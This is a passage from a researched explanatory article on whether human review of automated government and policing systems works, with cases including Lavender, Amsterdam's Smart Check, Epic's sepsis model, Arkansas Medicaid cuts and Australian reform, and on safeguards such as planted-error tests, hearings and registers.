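Police outside Detroit have made such arrests too. The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people after facial recognition matches without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software, so the records don't show how common this is across the country. But they do show that officers often fail to look for more evidence despite a written warning. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit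 police can no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. This rule is more useful than a warning because it specifies what evidence isn't enough.

### Twenty seconds per target

Human review may be brief even when lives depend on the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said it rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that it had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew from a sample that it was wrong about 10% of the time. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

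At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Checking a target's sex would remove women the system had wrongly marked, but it couldn't reveal that a man was a civilian, so a reviewer could do this check perfectly and still approve almost all the wrong targets.

The army denied this account. It said it didn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that the army had at first required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops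 had attacked without corroborating the predictions at all.

Outsiders can't verify how long the reviews took. The officers' accounts and the army's denial are partly compatible, because an army can require independent checks that some units skip. Records of how long each approval took and what evidence it relied on could settle much of the dispute, but the army hasn't published them.

### What official descriptions leave out

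Civilian agencies publish more, but often not what a reader needs to judge the review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the Canadian government's published assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Officers also screen the applicants the software found eligible before they get a visa. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis.

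This design is thoughtful because wrongly finding an applicant eligible doesn't hurt them, and officers can't defer to an analysis they never see. But officers might still draw conclusions from which files reach them. An officer deciding eligibility may realise that the software didn't approve these applicants automatically, and look for something wrong with them.

The department reports that it logs overrides and tests for bias, but many of the documents aren't public, so outsiders can't check how often officers disagree with the software. Applicants know even less and try to work out the criteria from one another's experiences on Reddit. One post described a traveller who was refused partly for insufficient funds after reporting C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. Posts like this can't establish why an officer refused an application, but they show how little applicants may learn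 from a refusal letter.

In November 2025 Canada published its first federal AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal bodies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, yet the entries rarely described how those employees learned to interpret the output or recognise failures. One border system draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The register has almost nothing on how officers review the system's flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a compulsory search.

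The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications so that officers can process them faster. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. That may be accurate, but an officer who reads only the condensed version is reviewing what the tool displays, not the whole application. Because of the register's gaps, the public has to trust that officers review cases well, though the gaps don't prove that they review them badly.

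### How to tell a real review from a formality

Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them and override 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, but a reviewer who overrides only wrong recommendations cuts the number of errors to 50, while one who overrides only correct recommendations raises it to 150.

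| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Poor reviewer | 3 | 47 | 144 |

Both reviewers override 5% of the software's recommendations, but one reduces the number of errors by 40% and the other increases it by 44%. An override rate near zero is a warning sign if the software is known to make mistakes, but a higher rate isn't reassuring until somebody checks which recommendations the reviewers changed.

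Planting errors is a direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice. A benefits agency could mix 60 test files with known errors into the normal workload, and make sure that no decision on them reached a real claimant. If reviewers caught 45, the agency could estimate that they catch roughly 63 to 84% of similar errors. The test files should include cases that the software wrongly failed to flag, and should resemble its actual mistakes, because obvious errors would make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

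An agency that claims to have meaningful review should be able to show that it meets these conditions:

- **Time.** Reviewers have enough minutes per case to read the evidence, and work logs show that they use them.
- **Separate information.** They can see the original documents and contact the person affected, and they record what they checked besides the software's output.
- **Independent judgement.** In a random sample of cases, they decide before seeing the output. The agency compares these decisions with those in similar cases where they saw it first.
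- **Authority.** They can change the outcome themselves, unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, and no performance target counts justified overrides against them.
- **Useful overrides.** People who don't know what the software recommended re-examine a sample of cases, and find that overrides correct more harm than they cause.
- **Detection.** Under a normal workload, reviewers catch a minimum share of planted errors, which the agency sets in advance according to how much harm a missed error would do.

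## Which other safeguards work?

A reviewer sees one case at a time, after the institution has built or bought its system. Other safeguards apply earlier, while the institution can still reject the system, or later, when someone appeals or an outsider asks what an agency has automated.

### Testing a system and giving it up

Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model with most of the recommended safeguards, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. The model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and passed those above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Its designers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model that people can inspect. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's privacy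 officer and outside consultants approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop.

The first version failed the city's own bias test. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
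|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. With such different base rates, the model couldn't treat both groups equally on every measure. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

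To do this, its data scientists adjusted the training data to give less weight to past non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't. In tests on earlier applications, this closed most of the gap but widened the one between parents and people without children.

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted it. The city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November.

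A pilot of that size can't measure bias precisely. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 12% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men. Even if it treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have kept the model from flagging too many people. But the city had promised fewer investigations and could not rule out discrimination, so stopping was reasonable.

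In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. This is a good reason to test a system on current cases before its output has any effect. Amsterdam did that with its first version by having investigators re-examine flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. It skipped this test for the corrected version, so people flagged by that version faced real investigations.

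Hospitals and agencies that buy software need local tests too. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis tool when Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

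Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the tool before using it. In 2022 the company revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the original tool did little better than guessing on predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy came from data that doctors generated by acting on their own suspicions. A university hospital has the statisticians to discover this, but a small hospital would probably have to rely on someone else's test, done on different patients.

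### Giving advice where people need it

An accurate system can still give advice that adds little to what its users know. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested a remedy with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. The participants could see which job an applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Someone who used either piece of information alone, and used it perfectly, would get 76% of decisions right.

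| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Software's best prediction, for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Software's best prediction, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Tuned to sales and communications, withheld for some types | 80.1% |
| Tuned to sales and communications, for every applicant | 81.6% |

Withholding some of the advice helped, and so did aiming it at the cases people found hard. For example, at least half of the applicants with personality type E were good, so the ordinary software recommended hiring them all. But the share was that high partly because some were engineers, whom participants would have hired anyway. Among the rest, fewer than half were good, so the software tuned to the hard cases recommended rejecting type E, and participants generally overrode it for engineers. The difference between the top two results in the table was not statistically significant,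 so the experiment doesn't show that advising on every applicant is better than advising on only some.

The tuned software would have made more mistakes than the ordinary software if it had decided alone, so an agency that tested the two without users would buy the wrong one. The tuned version also depends on users feeling free to disagree with it. In an office where managers penalised overrides, it would lead staff to reject good engineers.

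An agency would find this harder to design than McLaughlin and Spiess did, because the researchers knew which applicants were good and could tell participants exactly how the software worked. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their software wrong. The benefits were clearer among those who got every question right.

Researchers have also tested designs that delay the output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to choose first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation. However, participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so employers who use them may face complaints.

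Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not the advice was right.

Having reviewers commit to a decision before they see the software's helps only if they make fewer mistakes than the software. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the software is right and the reviewer initially wrong in 150, and the reverse is true in 60. Suppose also that reviewers switch to the software's answer in 70% of these cases normally, but in only 50% if they commit first. Committing first would then preserve 12 correct decisions but prevent 30 corrections. If the reviewer were the better judge and the 150 and 60 were swapped, it would preserve 30 and prevent 12. An agency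 would have to measure both error rates to know whether to require this.

### Hearings before payments stop

If the earlier safeguards fail, the person affected needs a way to stop the mistake before it does damage. The best-known legal protection of this kind comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which predates most government software. The US Supreme Court held that officials could not end someone's welfare payments without giving them a hearing first. New York already offered a hearing afterwards, but the Court reasoned that an eligible recipient might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

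Under the ruling, recipients must get advance notice with reasons, and they can present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial official. The official must base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the reasons for it. An unexplained risk score is hard to reconcile with the duty to state reasons, because the recipient can't question it.

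Continuing payments until a hearing costs money, but usually less than claimants would lose if payments stopped. In the earlier fraud example, the software flagged 9,000 dishonest claimants and 49,500 honest ones. If the benefit were $200 a week and hearings took eight weeks, paying everyone flagged in the meantime would give $14.4 million to dishonest claimants, while stopping their payments would withhold $79.2 million from honest ones.

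The Court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Evidence that most of a system's flags are wrong should help a claimant under this test, but the agency usually holds that evidence, if anyone has collected it.

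A dispute over home care in Arkansas shows what notice and a court case can achieve. In 2016 the state switched from nurses to an algorithm for deciding how many hours of care disabled people on Medicaid needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices hadn't adequately explained the cuts. In a separate state case, the lawyers were able to question officials and the algorithm's designer. They learned that the software had left out diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, errors that mostly reduced people's hours. In 2018 a state judge barred the system because the department had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

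After the ruling, Arkansas introduced a new assessment with a different algorithm in 2019, and more people lost their care. In 2022 a federal appeals court let some of them sue officials over inadequate notices. A lawsuit can force an agency to reveal how a system works, but it takes years and depends on finding a lawyer willing to learn the software.

Notifying claimants also achieves little if they must then disprove the software's output, as Robodebt required. A better rule lets the agency open an inquiry when the software flags someone, but makes it produce evidence before it collects any money. Australia adopted part of this rule in 2026 for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. Under amendments described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026),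 the agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, allow them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. Participants who haven't kept the required records can offer other evidence. But much still depends on what the agency does when a participant doesn't respond.

### Registers and audits

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know that there was one. In October 2025 Australia's information regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy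 on it.

The other 19 weren't necessarily hiding anything, because an agency may never have used its authority, and OAIC didn't ask whether it had. OAIC found outside evidence of automation at two of them. Members of the public couldn't tell whether the remaining 17 used it. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a news report on the website of independent MP Kate Chaney, wrongly treats all 23 as users.

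Definitions are part of the problem. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an agency that publicly stated it didn't use AI without human oversight, but had software that calculated fees automatically. The agency presumably didn't count this software as AI. OAIC has since updated its guidance to agencies, according to its *Icon alert edition 30* (2026). Gregor's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) reports that a new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies begins on 10 December 2026. This should reveal more systems, though few people read a privacy policy before applying for a benefit.

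Detailed register entries can also mislead readers. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check lists the data the system used, the staff who checked its flags and the training they received against automation bias. The entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly marks the system as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff do. Results from the live pilot had contradicted both claims almost two years earlier. Registers would be more useful if agencies had to add test results and the reasons for ending a project.

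Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to assess a system's likely impact and publish the assessment before using the system. Systems with a greater impact need outside review and more human involvement. In April 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. By then, the government had published only 18 assessments. The directive doesn't cover every tool on the list, so these figures don't give a compliance rate, but the gap suggests that many systems either weren't assessed as required or fell outside the rule.

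Mandatory audits have a similar weakness if organisations can decide for themselves whether the rule applies. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to publish an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18. An employer can avoid this requirement by concluding that its software doesn't influence hiring enough for the rule to apply, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

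Enforcement has been weak as well. State auditors reported in December 2025 that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A required audit also tests only what the law specifies. New York's audit measures selection rates by sex and race, so a tool that picked applicants at random could pass.

### Australia's competing rules

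In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions across government, but Australia still doesn't have one. Politicians have since taken three approaches.

| Proposal | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government framework | Would set common rules for federal agencies | Promised again in July 2026, without a bill or date |
| Kate Chaney's bill | Would require a public register, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to review | Introduced on 7 September 2026 |
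| NDIS amendment | Lets software take more of the agency's actions, with some safeguards | Law since 20 August 2026 |

The Australian government has been slow to reform automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). Eighteen months later, the government was still promising only to "develop a framework" (*AI Consumer safety priorities*).

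Meanwhile, the government widened automation in disability support. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force, and its automation powers took effect a week after it was signed into law, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose of the automation as administrative work such as processing claims and payments.

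iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill's wording went further, covering "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and making a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said automated decisions would be harder to review. Parliament later added protections, including the rules on debt notices and an independent review that must examine appeal rights. The welfare council ACOSS welcomed some of the late changes but warned that automating discretion could recreate the conditions for Robodebt, according to abilityNEWS.

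A law New Zealand passed in May 2026 sets a clearer limit. Its welfare ministry will automate decisions that are straightforward and need no discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). This should keep software from deciding questions such as how much help a disabled person reasonably needs. But it wouldn't have prevented Robodebt, whose averaging involved no discretion. An agency also needs independent legal advice on whether the rule it has programmed matches the statute.

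Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would apply one standard to the whole government. Chaney argues that fixing systems one at a time doesn't prevent the next failure in a different system. Her example is the aged-care tool, where assessors may now override a result only if it is "clearly incorrect". The bill addresses the main gaps OAIC found and would give people a right to review before a scandal forces the government to create one. Its effect would depend on who decides which decisions are high-risk, as New York's experience suggests. Private members' bills also rarely pass in Australia without government support.

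### What the safeguards cost

Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consultant. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, so a successful model would have recovered the development and testing costs in about three months. The city got no usable system, but it spent a tiny fraction of the A$2.4 billion that Robodebt eventually cost the Australian government. One council member thought Amsterdam could have spent the money on more staff to talk to the people it was trying to reach.

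Delay can do harm too. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a health service that screens 100,000 women a year spent an extra year on local tests before using AI, and AI would have helped as much there, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening that year. Not all of those cancers would have been dangerous, but the harm is still a good reason to start local tests early and to end them once the results are clear.

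Rejecting a system can also leave a worse one in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times. An agency that tests software should hold its existing process to the same standard, or it may reject a flawed tool in favour of a process it has examined less closely.

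Much of the expense comes from using predictions to decide whom to investigate or refuse. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That algorithm would still need testing, because it could overlook the same groups every time. But a wrong flag would usually lead to an unnecessary letter, and nobody would need a hearing to get their rent money back.
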